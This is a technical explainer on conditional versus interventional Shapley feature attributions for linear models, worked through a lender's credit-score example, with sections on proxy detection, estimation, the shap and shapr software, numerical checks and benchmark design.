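With more than two features, a feature with a zero coefficient can receive conditional credit even if it is uncorrelated with the output. Suppose a score depends only on income (x1), and the lender also records inheritances (x2) and savings (x3). Inheritances are uncorrelated with income, but savings have a correlation of 0.6 with both. Knowing only the inheritance does not change the expected income. High savings suggest a high income, but a large inheritance could also explain them, so it lowers the expected income once savings are known.

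With β1 = 1, three of the four coalitions that inheritance can join give it nothing. The exception is the coalition {savings}, which has weight 1/6. Given savings, the covariance of income and inheritance is 0 − 0.6 × 0.6 = −0.36, and the variance of inheritance is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. The slope is −0.36/0.64 = −0.5625, and multiplying it by the residual z2 − 0.6z3 and the weight gives

φ2 = −0.094(z2 − 0.6z3)

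Someone with average savings and an inheritance two standard deviations above the mean gets −0.19 points for the inheritance, even though inheritance has a zero coefficient in the model and the model's output is statistically independent of it.

The three-feature formulas in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* confirm this. Setting the correlation of the first two features to 0, the other correlations to 0.6 and the coefficients to (1, 0, 0) leaves only the terms in z2 and z3. The factor on z2 is (1/6) × (−0.36/0.64) = −0.094, and the factor on z3 is (1/6) × (0.6/0.64 − 0.6) = 0.056, which is 0.6 × 0.094.

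An unused Gaussian feature gets no credit in any case exactly when it has zero covariance with the output given every possible coalition of the other features. The variance shares show why this condition is necessary. A feature's share is the average product of its attribution and the output's deviation from its mean, so if the attribution is zero in every case, the share is zero. The share is also a weighted sum of squared terms, one for each coalition. Squares cannot cancel, so each term must be zero too. The condition holds if no chain of nonzero covariances links the feature to a used feature. In the inheritance example, savings complete such a chain, and inheritance gets 3.4% of the variance.

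Interactions between features create credit in a different way. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen consider an outcome equal to the product of two independent standard normal features, Z and W, plus noise. A third feature, Q, has correlation ρ with Z. Q is uncorrelated with the outcome and doesn't help predict it alone, but it does help when W is known and Z is not. Q's Shapley share of the explained variance is therefore ρ²/6, or about 11% at ρ = 0.8.

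### The two dummy conditions

Giving savings credit despite their zero coefficient is consistent with Shapley's dummy condition, because the condition concerns the value function v rather than the model's coefficients. In the first example, the conditional version of v({savings}) is 1.2 points above v(∅), so savings are not a dummy player.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, trace the confusion to the use of two functions, the model f and the value function v. Shapley's dummy condition applies to v. They state a different one for f, which requires that a feature get zero if changing it never changes the model's output, whatever the other features are. Janzing and colleagues resolve the apparent contradiction in the same way. Interventional attributions satisfy both conditions, because a feature that never changes f can't change the average of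 f over replacement values. Conditional attributions satisfy only Shapley's condition.

*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) calls the condition on v Pointwise Null and the condition on f Functional Null. It adds that conditional attributions also fail the functional version of symmetry. For example, let f = x1 + x2, and let an unused x3 have a correlation of 0.8 with x1 and none with x2. When every deviation is 1, the conditional attributions of x1, x2 and x3 are 0.6, 1 and 0.4. The model treats x1 and x2 identically and their values are equal, but their attributions differ because part of x1's credit goes to x3.

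Shapley's uniqueness theorem doesn't settle which dummy condition an explanation should satisfy, because both versions apply his rule exactly, each to its own v.

### Whether the credit is a fault

Sundararajan and Najmi consider it natural to require zero attribution for features that the model does not reference. They show how conditional attribution can violate this requirement, using f = y² and a rare case in which x and y both equal 5, values that occur in no other case. The output is 25 and the mean is about 2.5, so there are about 22.5 points to divide. Half of them go to x because knowing that x = 5 identifies the case and therefore reveals y, which makes x as informative as y in this case.

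They found the same effect in data on 442 diabetes patients. Their linear model used only three of ten features, and the other seven still received conditional credit. This evidence is limited because some of the credit may come from having too few similar patients. They estimated the conditional means by averaging over patients with similar values. As they point out, matching on exact values gives every feature the same attribution when no two patients share a value, whatever the model is. The Gaussian formulas show that credit would remain even with unlimited data, as long as the features are correlated.

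Verdinelli and Wasserman propose as an axiom that a population measure of a feature's importance should be zero if and only if the regression function does not depend on that feature. Shapley shares of variance violate this axiom. Verdinelli and Wasserman also ask why a feature's importance should depend on how it performs in submodels, most of which predict poorly. This question is especially hard to answer for an unused feature, because all its credit comes from coalitions that lack at least one used feature.

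*Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem in engineering, where analysts want to know which uncertain inputs of a simulation they can safely ignore. An input that the simulation never uses should be the easiest to rule out, but its Shapley effect can be substantial. Engineers in this field call this "Shapley's joke".

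On the other side, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen write that giving a proxy shared credit "is not an error". They want to know how much a feature helps predict an outcome in the population, and a correlated proxy does help when the feature it stands for is missing. Chen and colleagues make a similar argument about models that researchers fit to study a natural process. If several formulas fit the data about equally well, a feature's coefficient may be zero in one of them by accident, and the dummy condition on f then gives zero credit to a feature that may matter in the world.

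One side asks whether the program uses savings, and the other asks whether savings carry information about the score. A zero coefficient means that the program does not use savings, regardless of the population. Savings can still carry information about the score, but whether they do depends on the population.

The defence shows that the credit is legitimate, but the number is still hard to interpret. In the first example, learning that the applicant's savings are 1.5 raises the expected score by 1.2 points. That figure measures what savings reveal about the score. The conditional attribution is 0.6 because savings join before income in half of the orders and add nothing in the rest. If the lender also listed an exact copy of savings, the attribution would fall to 0.4 because savings would join first in only a third of the orders, even though they would reveal as much about the score as before.

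Herin and colleagues propose a different way to divide variance, called proportional marginal effects, which weights the orders unequally. With two features, each feature's share is proportional to the variance it explains when it joins last. An unused feature explains nothing then, so its share is zero. In the running example, income explains 2.56 when it joins last and savings 0.64, so their shares are 80% and 20%, compared with 63% and 37% for the Shapley effects. If the two features are exact copies, neither explains anything when it joins last, and the extended definition splits the variance equally between them. The unused feature's share therefore jumps from 0 to one half when ρ reaches 1.

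Herin and colleagues suggest reporting both measures, since the Shapley effects show that an unused input carries information and the proportional effects show that the model does not need it. *Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2023), which deals with radiation doses from CT scans, also recommends the combination. The proportional method requires that no coalition has a negative value. Explained variance is never negative, but a single prediction's difference from the mean can be, so the method does not apply directly to single-case attributions.

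### Detecting reliance on an excluded attribute

Chen and colleagues suggest using this credit to detect a model's indirect dependence on a sensitive attribute. A lender may leave age out of its model, for example, but the model can still depend on age through features correlated with it. If age is included in the conditional attributions with a coefficient of zero, any credit it receives might reveal that dependence. Chen and colleagues note that other methods, such as correlation analysis, can do the same.

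The suggestion works when the model uses only one feature. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (2018) defines a proxy as a part of the model that both influences the output and is statistically associated with the protected attribute. In the credit (ρ/2)β1z2, β1 measures influence and ρ measures association, so the credit is zero for everyone if either is zero. But the credit is half of what a regression of the scores on age would predict for this applicant, so the Shapley calculation gives no information beyond that regression.

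With more features, conditional credit can falsely indicate that a model contains a proxy for a sensitive attribute. If x2 in the inheritance example is the sensitive attribute, it is independent of income, the only feature the model uses. The scores therefore have the same distribution at every value of the attribute, and the model contains no proxy for it. The attribute still gets credit because it is correlated with savings, which the model doesn't use either.

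The credit may not even depend on the person's own value of the attribute. Take f = x1 − x3, where x1 and x3 are uncorrelated and each has a correlation of 0.6 with the sensitive attribute x2. The two associations cancel in the output, which is independent of x2. The attribute's credit works out to

φ2 = 0.094(z1 − z3)

This formula doesn't contain z2, so two people of very different ages would get the same credit for age if their other features were the same. An auditor might still find the signal useful, since x1 and x3 are both proxies for age and offset each other. But the auditor would learn this more directly from the two coefficients and the two correlations.

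False negatives can't occur with Gaussian features if the auditor checks everyone's attributions. If the protected attribute gets zero credit in every case, it is uncorrelated with the output and therefore independent of it. But many protected attributes are binary or categorical, and for these the guarantee fails. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State et al., 2023) gives a counterexample in which x1 is −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability, the protected attribute is x1², and the model is a multiple of x1 plus a constant. Knowing the attribute never changes the expected output, so the attribute gets zero credit for everyone. But if the model is f = x1 and the lender approves scores above 1.5, it approves half of the group whose attribute is 4 and nobody in the group whose attribute is 1.

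Conditional credit also doesn't show whether a model uses a feature directly or only through a correlated one. With f = x1 and ρ = 0.8, the sensitive attribute x2 gets 0.4z2. It would get the same credit from f = x1 + 0.4x2 with uncorrelated features, where the model uses it directly. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that this can mislead an audit. An auditor checking that a feature plays no role in the model may see its conditional credit and wrongly conclude that the model uses it. The interventional attribution avoids this error because it gives no credit to a feature with a zero coefficient.

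Even when a model really depends on a feature, that need not be discrimination. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) points out that a model does not necessarily use the features that could serve as a proxy, and that using them does not necessarily leave the protected group worse off. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) adds that a model's output may correlate with gender only because gender correlates with a relevant feature such as education. The size of an attribution can't show whether a feature is a legitimate basis for a decision.

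Mougan and colleagues propose testing the attributions of the other features instead. They train a second model to predict a person's group from those attributions, and if it does better than chance, they conclude that the first model treats the groups differently. In one of their examples, f = x1 + x2, and the distributions of x1 and x2 are swapped between the two groups, so one group averages 2 on x1 and −2 on x2, while the other averages −2 on x1 and 2 on x2. The scores have the same distribution in both groups, but the attributions do not, and the test detects the difference. The paper measures deviations from each group's own mean; the attributions differ even more with population means, which are zero here. For a linear model with interventional attributions, the test checks whether the features the model uses can predict the group, so it flags legitimate features as readily as illegitimate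 ones.

A lender with a linear model can more simply calculate how the expected score changes with age. If all variables have unit variance, the change per standard deviation of age is the sum of βj × (the correlation of feature j with age). Suppose age has a correlation of 0.3 with income and 0.1 with savings. In the running example, the total is 2 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.7 points, of which income accounts for 0.6. The conditional attribution of age is about 0.3 points per standard deviation (plus tiny terms for income and savings), and it doesn't show which feature is responsible.

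## Estimating the attributions from data and checking the result

A lender with real applicants has a fitted formula and a table of past cases, but not the true means or the true covariance matrix Σ. To get conditional attributions, the lender has to:

1. estimate each feature's mean and the covariance matrix from a sample of the reference population;
2. choose between going through every coalition and sampling some of the orders in which features can join;
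3. build the attribution matrix A;
4. subtract the means from each applicant's values and multiply the result by A.

Only the last step has to happen again for each new applicant.

### Estimating the means and covariances

With two features, a modest sample is enough. For n Gaussian cases, an estimated correlation has a standard error of about (1 − ρ²)/√n, which is 0.064 for ρ = 0.6 and 100 applicants. Income's gap is −0.5ρ in case A and 1.5ρ in case B, so this error typically shifts its conditional attribution by 0.03 points in case A and 0.1 in case B. Errors in the estimated means have a larger effect, about 0.2 points in income's attribution under either version, but the shift is the same for every applicant and so doesn't affect comparisons between them.

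Estimation is harder with many features and few cases. Suppose 50 features are independent and the sample has 100 cases. A regression of one feature on the other 49 will explain about half of its variance in the sample by chance. Conditional attributions computed from the sample covariance matrix would therefore move credit between independent features. An analyst can reduce the problem by shrinking the estimated covariances toward zero or by splitting the features into blocks.

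### Sampling the orders

With more than about 20 features, an analyst usually has to sample orders, and one matrix factorisation per order is enough.

List the features in the chosen order and write Σ = LDLᵀ, where L has ones on its diagonal and zeros above it, and D is diagonal (a form of the Cholesky factorisation). The matrix L⁻¹ turns the deviations z into residuals r, the part of each feature that the earlier ones fail to predict. Since z = Lr, the output's deviation from its mean is βᵀz = (Lᵀβ)ᵀr. Each feature's contribution is again a slope times its residual, and the slopes are the entries of Lᵀβ. The attribution matrix for one order R is therefore

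A_R = diag(Lᵀβ) L⁻¹

and A is the average of A_R over all orders. With income first, the lender's model has Lᵀβ = (2.6, 1), and A_R has rows (2.6, 0) and (−0.6, 1). With savings first, the rows are (2, −1.2) and (0, 2.2). Their average is the matrix from before, with rows (2.3, −0.6) and (−0.3, 1.6).

Goldwasser and Hooker give the sampling error. The variance of an average over m random orders is the variance of a single order's contribution divided by m. In case A, income adds 2.6 or 0.8, so one order has a standard deviation of 0.9 and a thousand orders have a standard error of about 0.03. For two features, the standard deviation for one order is

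|ρ| × |β2z1 + β1z2| / 2

For a given case, the variation in the estimates grows in proportion to the correlation. Chen and colleagues observed this pattern in a three-feature test, where they estimated the attributions 20 times with a fixed number of sampled coalitions and recorded how much the estimates varied. The estimates didn't vary when the features were independent, and they converged more slowly at higher correlations.

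The contributions of x1 in that test case show how much slower. When every pair of features has the same correlation and every deviation is 1, the figures are:

| ρ | Standard deviation of x1's contribution | Random orders for a standard error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 3,000 |
| 0.5 | 1.38 | 19,000 |
| 0.9 | 2.53 | 64,000 |

(Nobody needs to sample with three features, which have only six orders, but the same thing happens with thirty.)

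Pairing each random order with its reverse makes the estimates much more precise. With two features, a single pair gives the exact answer. In the test case at ρ = 0.5, the standard error for x1 is 0.47 from one such pair and 0.97 from two unrelated orders. The R package shapr similarly pairs each sampled coalition with the features left out of it. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) report in *shapr* that pairing plus a correction to the sampling weights matched the accuracy of the standard method with 5% to 50% of the coalitions.

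Chen and colleagues took six hours to estimate the matrices for their study of 1,000 genes, using 1,000 samples on a 2018 MacBook Pro. That time reflects one program on one older laptop. For a single fixed model, one factorisation per order takes about M³/3 multiplications, or some 330 billion for 1,000 orders of 1,000 genes, which a current laptop can do within minutes.

shapr can also decide for itself when to stop. For each case, it divides the largest standard error of any feature by the difference between the largest and smallest attributions, and it stops when the median of this ratio over the cases falls below a threshold such as 0.01. With random orders, case B would reach 0.01 after about 40 orders, because its attributions of 2.9 and −1.9 are far apart. Case A would need about 51,000, because 1.7 and 1.3 are close. The median can therefore meet the threshold while many individual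 cases are still well above it.

### Software

The Python package shap grew out of Lundberg and Lee's paper, and its LinearExplainer class computes both versions for linear models. For the conditional version, it uses only the mean and covariance of the data supplied, and by default it draws 1,000 samples to estimate the matrix. Chen and colleagues published this method. SHAP's *Math behind LinearExplainer with correlation feature perturbation* gives the algebra, but its last line, φ = βTx, omits the term for the means, so anyone copying it should centre the features first.

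SHAP has changed the option for choosing between conditional and interventional attributions more than once, so older tutorials may not run. Version 0.45.0 (March 2024) removed the feature_dependence parameter, according to SHAP's *Release notes*. Its successor, feature_perturbation, has a setting called "correlation_dependent" for conditional attributions. According to SHAP's documentation, this parameter is now deprecated too and will be removed in a future release. Users now choose a "masker", an object that fills in the unknown features. The Impute masker gives conditional attributions, while the Independent and Partition maskers give interventional ones.

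Version 0.52.0, released in May 2026, also logs a message when the package uses only a subset of the background data. To avoid basing the covariance matrix on fewer cases than expected, an analyst can compute the mean and covariance separately and supply them to the package.

shapr's Gaussian method estimates the means and covariances from the training data, draws the unknown features from their normal distribution given the known ones, and averages the model's outputs, with 1,000 draws by default. A linear model doesn't need the draws, since its average output is its output at the conditional means. They only add noise, with a standard error of about 0.03 points for the lender's applicants if the draws for different coalitions are independent. The package's separate-regression method avoids this noise if it uses linear regressions, as Aanes did.

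shapr also requires the user to supply the mean output, under the name phi0. If this number is too high by d, every attribution is too low by d/M, because each feature joins first in 1/M of the orders. Suppose the lender enters 51 instead of 50. Case A's conditional attributions become 1.2 and 0.8, which still add up to the score minus the number entered.

Norsk Regnesentral, the Norwegian Computing Center, released shapr 1.0.8 in January 2026, and the Python wrapper, shaprpy, reached version 0.4.3 the same month. Norsk Regnesentral's own package repository has since listed shapr 1.1.0.

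### Numerical checks

Four checks take little time, but they cover different mistakes.

| Check | Fails if | Can pass despite |
|---|---|---|
| The attributions sum to f(x) minus the mean output | the mean output or a coefficient is wrong | wrong covariances, too few orders |
| Each column of A sums to that feature's coefficient | the matrix omits a feature or misplaces an entry | wrong covariances, too few orders |
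| A diagonal covariance matrix gives βizi | the coefficients, means or signs are wrong | errors in the use of covariances |
| Two correlated features give the closed form | the regression slopes or Shapley weights are wrong | errors in inverting larger matrices |

The first two checks can't show whether the analyst sampled enough orders, because the sums are right even after a single order. The diagonal check can't either, since independent features contribute the same amount in every order. The simplest test for sampling error is to repeat the calculation with a different random seed.

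The lender's case A is a good two-feature check. Conditional attributions should come out as (1.7, 1.3), while (2, 1) means the software is computing interventional attributions. Natural units, with standard deviations of 10 and 20, are better for this check because standardising the features hides mistakes in how the software handles unequal variances.

With two features, the calculation never inverts anything larger than a single number, so a three-feature check is also worthwhile. Coefficients of 1, 2 and 3, with all correlations 0.5 and all deviations from the mean 1, should give attributions of 1.58, 2 and 2.42. Each feature's attributions should also average to zero over the cases used to estimate the means. If they don't, the analyst has probably mixed two reference populations.

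### Duplicate features

The Gaussian formula needs the inverse of Σ_SS, which doesn't exist when the coalition S contains two copies of the same feature. For the two copies alone, with unit variances, all four entries of Σ_SS are 1, so its determinant is 1 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 0. In a regression on both copies, any split of the weight between them predicts equally well because they carry the same information.

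It is easy to include an exact copy of a feature by accident, for example by recording the same amount in pounds and in pence. The covariance matrix then has no inverse. The same happens when the data include a total alongside all its parts, or a yes/no column for every category of one variable, since those columns always sum to 1. It also happens when a sample has no more cases than features, even if no feature duplicates another. Rounding can hide the problem, because a determinant that should be zero may come out as a tiny number, and the computer then returns an inverse with enormous entries and no error message. Since version 0.52.0, LinearExplainer warns when the covariance matrix has no inverse.

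The failure is only numerical. The conditional expectations still exist, and the order argument from the section on unused features gives each exact copy an equal share. There are three ways to get the software to agree:

- Remove the redundant features from a coalition before inverting its matrix, but keep them in the list of features.
- Use a pseudo-inverse, which picks one of the equally good sets of weights. Every set gives the same prediction for a case whose copies really are equal.
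- Add a small number λ to every variance. For f = βx1 with one unused copy, λ = 0.01 gives the copy 0.495βz1 instead of 0.5βz1.

Dropping the copy from the feature list also works, but it can change the other features' attributions, because conditional attributions depend on which features are listed.

### Error in the fitted coefficients

So far we have treated the coefficients as given. This is right for explaining a particular program, because its coefficients are known exactly. But to learn about the process behind repayment, the lender must estimate the coefficients, and correlated features make those estimates unstable.

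Suppose the lender fits two coefficients by least squares, which minimises the squared prediction errors, to n cases whose outcomes vary around the true formula with noise variance σ². Treat the means and Σ as known, with unit variances. The fitted coefficients then have covariance matrix (σ²/n)Σ⁻¹, up to small-sample corrections:

variance of each coefficient = (σ²/n) / (1 − ρ²)

covariance of the two = −(σ²/n) × ρ / (1 − ρ²)

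It helps to look at their sum and difference, whose errors are uncorrelated:

variance of (β1 + β2) = (σ²/n) × 2 / (1 + ρ)

variance of (β1 − β2) = (σ²/n) × 2 / (1 − ρ)

At ρ = 0.95, the variances of the estimated sum and difference of the coefficients are 1.03σ²/n and 40σ²/n. The data determine the sum much more precisely than the difference because many applicants are high on both features or low on both, and few are high on one and low on the other.

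The interventional attribution of feature 1 at z1 = 1 is β1, which is half the sum plus half the difference. Its variance is ¼ × 1.03 + ¼ × 40 = 10.3, in units of σ²/n. The conditional attribution at (1, 1) is

φ1 = 0.525β1 + 0.475β2 = 0.5(β1 + β2) + 0.025(β1 − β2)

The badly estimated difference has almost dropped out, and the variance is 0.25 × 1.03 + 0.000625 × 40 = 0.28. At (1, −1), the attribution is

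φ1 = 1.475β1 + 0.475β2 = 0.975(β1 + β2) + 0.5(β1 − β2)

Here the difference has the same weight as in the interventional attribution, and the variance is 0.98 + 10 = 11.0.

| Variance of φ1 at ρ = 0.95, in units of σ²/n | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Case (1, 1) | 10.3 | 0.28 |
| Case (1, −1) | 10.3 | 11.0 |
| Average over the population | 10.3 | 0.55 |

With 100 cases and σ = 1, the standard errors at (1, 1) are 0.32 for the interventional attribution and 0.05 for the conditional one. At (1, −1) they are 0.32 and 0.33. The model's prediction at (1, −1) is imprecise, with a variance of 40σ²/n, so no method of dividing it among the features could make every attribution precise.

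Such cases hardly ever occur at this correlation, so the conditional version has a much lower variance on average. Its variance averaged over the population is (1 − ρ²/2)σ²/n, which falls from σ²/n to half that as the features become more correlated. The interventional average is (σ²/n)/(1 − ρ²), which grows without limit.

According to the SHAP documentation, accounting for correlations will "prevent any problems arising from collinearity" (strong correlation between features). This is true in typical two-feature cases but not in unusual ones, and exact duplicates still make the matrix impossible to invert. A stable attribution also isn't necessarily the right one. In the lender's model at ρ = 0.95, the conditional attribution of income at (1, 1) is 1.53 and the interventional one is 2, so someone who wants the coefficient's own contribution can't use the conditional attribution as a less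 noisy estimate of it.

An analyst can use the bootstrap to account for errors in the coefficients, means and covariances together. The analyst draws n cases from the data with replacement, refits the model, rebuilds A, recomputes the attributions, and repeats the process several hundred times. With the closed forms, this takes little computation for a linear model with few features.

### Features that are not Gaussian

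The derivation of A uses only conditional means, so it holds for any distribution in which, for every coalition, the expected value of each unknown feature is a linear function of the known ones. This includes the elliptical distributions mentioned earlier. It also includes any two yes/no features, because a straight line can always pass through the averages of one feature at the two values of the other. The two-feature formula with unequal variances is therefore exact for yes/no features, whatever their proportions.

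The formula can give wrong attributions for three binary features. Let x1 and x2 be independent coin flips, and let x3 be 1 when they differ and 0 otherwise. Every pair is uncorrelated, so for the model f = x3 the formula gives all the credit to x3. When x1 = 1, x2 = 0 and x3 = 1, it gives attributions of 0, 0 and 1/2. The true conditional attributions are 1/12, 1/12 and 1/3, because x1 and x2 together determine x3.

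Skewed amounts such as income are a more common problem. Suppose the logarithms of income and savings are standard normal with a correlation of 0.6. For someone whose log income is two standard deviations below the mean, expected savings are 0.41 times the median. The linear formula gives 0.92, more than twice as much. Taking logarithms before fitting the model would solve this, but it would also change the model.

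shapr has several methods that keep the model and replace the Gaussian assumption:

- The Gaussian copula converts each feature to a normal scale by its ranks, applies the Gaussian formula there, and converts the results back. It suits the income example but not the coin flips.
- The empirical method averages over training cases similar to the one being explained, giving closer cases more weight.
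- Conditional inference trees sort the training cases into groups with similar known values and draw the unknown features from the matching group. They need a new tree for every coalition.
- A variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to fill in missing values, handles all coalitions with one fitted model.
- For purely categorical features, the package can count how often each combination occurs.

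Researchers can compare such methods without knowing the true attributions by using MSEv, the average squared difference between the model's output f(x) and the estimated v(S) over cases and coalitions. Lower values are better. Jullum and colleagues point out that MSEv can be used to rank methods but doesn't show how far the best one is from perfect, and that errors in v(S) may cancel in the attributions.

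A linear Gaussian model removes the first limitation, because the lowest possible score is the average variance of the output given the known features. For the lender, this variance is 0.64 when only income is known and 2.56 when only savings are known, so the lowest possible score is their average, 1.6. The interventional value function scores 2.5. The criterion rewards predicting the output from partial information, which interventional attributions aren't designed to do, so the higher score isn't evidence against them.

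### Tabular foundation models

A newer option is TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic datasets. It can make predictions for a new table without further training. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* uses it to predict a model's output from each coalition's features, which avoids fitting a separate regression model for each coalition.

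The paper's simulation used eight Gaussian features whose correlations weakened with distance, with values up to 0.9 between neighbours. The model included nonlinear terms and interactions, and the researchers compared each method's attributions with the true ones for 250 cases. TabPFN was the most accurate regression method, but methods that assume Gaussian or nearly Gaussian features were more accurate. Those Gaussian-based methods became notably less accurate when the researchers drew the features from the skewed Burr distribution instead.

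The tests on real data used MSEv. On abalone shell measurements, whose features have an average correlation of 0.89, TabPFN scored 1.14, the Gaussian copula 1.22 and the Gaussian method 1.35, compared with 8.68 for a method that assumes independence. For random forests and other models whose outputs change in steps, tree-based regressions were more accurate but sometimes far slower, taking 35 days on one dataset where TabPFN took three.

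The diabetes dataset is the most relevant to linear models because the model the researchers explained there, partial least squares, is linear in its features. TabPFN scored 0.125 at best and took about 12 minutes on a graphics card. Separate linear regressions scored 0.126 in about two seconds, and the Gaussian method scored 0.127. For a linear model on data like these, a more flexible method can improve the score only slightly.

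### Confidence intervals for importance

*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* estimates each feature's conditional share of the output's variance, with a 95% confidence interval. It models the dependence between features with a copula, Gaussian by default. The intervals describe importance across the population, so they don't apply to a single applicant's attributions.

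Its simulations use linear models with five features and 500 cases, so the exact answer is known. With independent features, the intervals contained the true share in 91% to 96% of samples. The author then correlated the first two features:

| Correlation | Coverage for feature 1 | Coverage for feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 95% |
| 0.3 | 97% | 90% |
| 0.6 | 93% | 78% |
| 0.9 | 73% | 68% |

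The estimates remain consistent, but the calculated standard errors are too small when features nearly duplicate each other, and larger samples don't fix this. Using the wrong copula can also make the intervals unreliable. When the data came from a Clayton copula, in which low values tend to occur together, intervals based on a Gaussian copula contained the true value only 80% and 88% of the time for the two dependent features.

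Another simulation tested an unused feature whose correlation with a used feature was 0.8. The conditional method found its importance significantly above zero in all 60 samples. An interventional version of the same estimator did so in 5% of samples, the rate expected from chance. For correlations of about 0.9 or more, the paper recommends bootstrap standard errors or a single importance for the group of correlated features.

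## Choosing between the two for a given purpose

Interventional attributions describe how the model uses each feature, and conditional attributions also reflect the information each feature carries about the others. Several research groups have run experiments to find out which is better, but most of these experiments used a criterion that one of the two attributions satisfies by definition.

### Two models that predict almost alike

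Suppose income and savings have a correlation of 0.99, and two lenders score the same applicants with different formulas, 50 + 2z1 and 50 + z1 + z2. The scores differ by z1 − z2, which has a standard deviation of 0.14 points, compared with about 2 for the scores themselves. If outcomes vary around the first formula with a standard deviation of 1, the second formula's mean squared error is 1.02 instead of 1, and an analyst would need a couple of hundred cases to notice the difference.

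For an applicant with income and savings both at 1, the two formulas give the same score, 52. The attributions for income and savings are:

| Formula | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| 50 + 2z1 | 2; 0 | 1.01; 0.99 |
| 50 + z1 + z2 | 1; 1 | 1; 1 |

An auditor checking whether a lender obeys a rule against using savings needs the interventional column, because the conditional attributions are almost the same for the first lender, which complies, and the second, which does not. An auditor checking whether people with low savings get low scores needs neither column and can regress the scores on savings, which gives a slope of 1.98 for the first lender's formula and 1.99 for the second's.

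An applicant who wants a higher score also needs to know what the program does with each entry. Under the first formula, extra savings are worth nothing, and someone who read the conditional 0.99 as a reason to save more would be disappointed. (Whether extra income would bring extra savings with it is a separate matter, which neither column covers.)

For a scientist who fitted one of these formulas to learn what drives repayment, the choice of formula may be an accident of the sample. The interventional attributions change with the formula, from (2, 0) to (1, 1), and would be (0, 2) for 50 + 2z2. The conditional attributions stay close to (1, 1) in all three cases, which is reassuring if the scientist wants a result that another sample would reproduce. But they come out at about half each whether income, savings or both drive repayment, so the scientist can't use them to find out which.

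The agreement holds only for typical applicants. For an applicant with income 1 and savings −1, the two scores differ by 2 points, and the conditional attributions are (2.99, −0.99) under the first formula and (1.99, −1.99) under the second.

### The loan experiment

Chen and colleagues studied the applicant's question using data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They trained a logistic regression to predict whether a borrower would default, from features such as age, the amount requested and the number of open bank accounts. For each applicant, they ranked the features by interventional and by conditional attribution. They then set up to ten features to their means, one at a time in ranked order, and recorded the predicted log-odds of default after each step.

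Averaged over applicants, the interventional ranking lowered the log-odds much faster. The results varied widely between applicants because those already close to the mean or unlikely to default have little to gain.

The interventional ranking could not have lost this test. The log-odds are linear in the features, so setting any group of features to their means lowers them by the sum of the group's interventional attributions. For a group of k features, the largest possible sum comes from the k largest attributions. The interventional ranking picks exactly those, for every k, every applicant and every dataset. Chen and colleagues come close to saying this themselves when they explain the result. They note that the interventional approach first changes the feature with the largest |βi(xi − μi)|, which moves a linear model's output the most. (The ranking has to keep the signs, though. Resetting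 a feature that protects the applicant would raise the predicted risk.)

The experiment can measure how much an applicant loses by following the conditional ranking. The first change the ranking suggests may gain the applicant nothing. In the earlier example where the score used income alone, the applicant with income of 0.5 and savings of 1.5 had conditional attributions of −0.1 for income and 0.6 for savings. The ranking puts savings first, even though changing savings has no effect on the score.

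The test also only roughly models what applicants can do. They can't set their age to the mean, and someone who changes their income will probably change other entries too. The result supports interventional attributions as a description of the program, which is how Chen and colleagues use it, but it is weaker evidence for using them to advise applicants.

### Benchmarks that contain the answer

Janzing and colleagues supported their argument for the interventional version with two simulations. In the first, they drew 1,000 sets of three Gaussian features with a random covariance matrix, set one feature's coefficient to zero and drew the other two at random. They computed interventional attributions with the shap package and conditional ones with shapr, and measured each attribution's error as its distance from the product of the coefficient and the deviation. The second simulation had ten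 features, three with zero coefficients. The interventional attributions had smaller errors in both simulations and were most precise for the features with zero coefficients.

They also used real smartphone measurements, with 10,299 cases and 561 features. In each of 1,000 runs, they picked four features at random, fitted a linear model to predict the fourth from the other three, and computed errors in the same way.

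The interventional attribution is the coefficient times the deviation. Measured against that product, an exact interventional calculation has zero error by definition, and the error of an exact conditional calculation is the difference between the two attributions. The histograms show how large this difference typically is in such data, plus some sampling noise. Someone who favors conditional attributions could accept every number in them.

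Janzing and colleagues support the benchmark with a causal argument: setting an input by hand leaves the other inputs unchanged. Their simulations do not strengthen this argument. They also write the output's deviation from its mean as the sum of the terms βi(xi − μi) and take each term as its feature's attribution. This does not by itself justify the benchmark, because the same total can be divided in other ways. In the lender's case A, (1.7, 1.3) and (2, 1) both add up to 3.

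Aas and colleagues had instead scored every method against the exact conditional attributions. The two benchmarks differ most for features that have no influence on the outcome. In their ten-feature linear simulation, the outcome was the sum of the first nine features plus noise, so the tenth had no influence. With all correlations at 0.5 and every feature one standard deviation above its mean, the tenth feature's conditional attribution is about 0.71. A method that gave it zero would be off by about 0.71 in their experiment but exactly right in the one by Janzing and colleagues.

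The case for conditional attributions therefore has to rest on the reasons Aas and colleagues give for their definition. They want v(S) to approximate the model's prediction for this person when only the features in S are known. The conditional mean is the guess with the smallest expected squared error. The interventional version uses average values for the unknown features, so it is a worse guess for someone with partial information, such as a loan officer with an incomplete file or a lender deciding which questions to put on a shorter form.

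Aas and colleagues also showed that the choice can matter a great deal in practice. They explained a model that predicted mortgage default from 28 features taken from customers' bank accounts, using a set of decision trees rather than a linear formula. For one customer, the same group of features raised the predicted probability of default the most under their method and lowered it the most under the original method, which assumes independence. They trusted their own result more because of the simulations, which had taken the conditional attributions as the truth.

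### Finding the genes behind an outcome

In their second experiment, Chen and colleagues judged both versions by a standard independent of either, so either could have done better. They took real gene-activity measurements from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random. They then simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of the measurements for those 40 genes plus Gaussian noise. A good explanation should rank those 40 genes near the top.

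They fitted a Lasso regression, which penalises the sum of the absolute coefficients and sets many of them to zero. They computed both kinds of attribution for many patients and ranked the genes by average absolute attribution. Both rankings included more of the true genes than a random list would, and the conditional ranking included more than the interventional one down to each position in the list.

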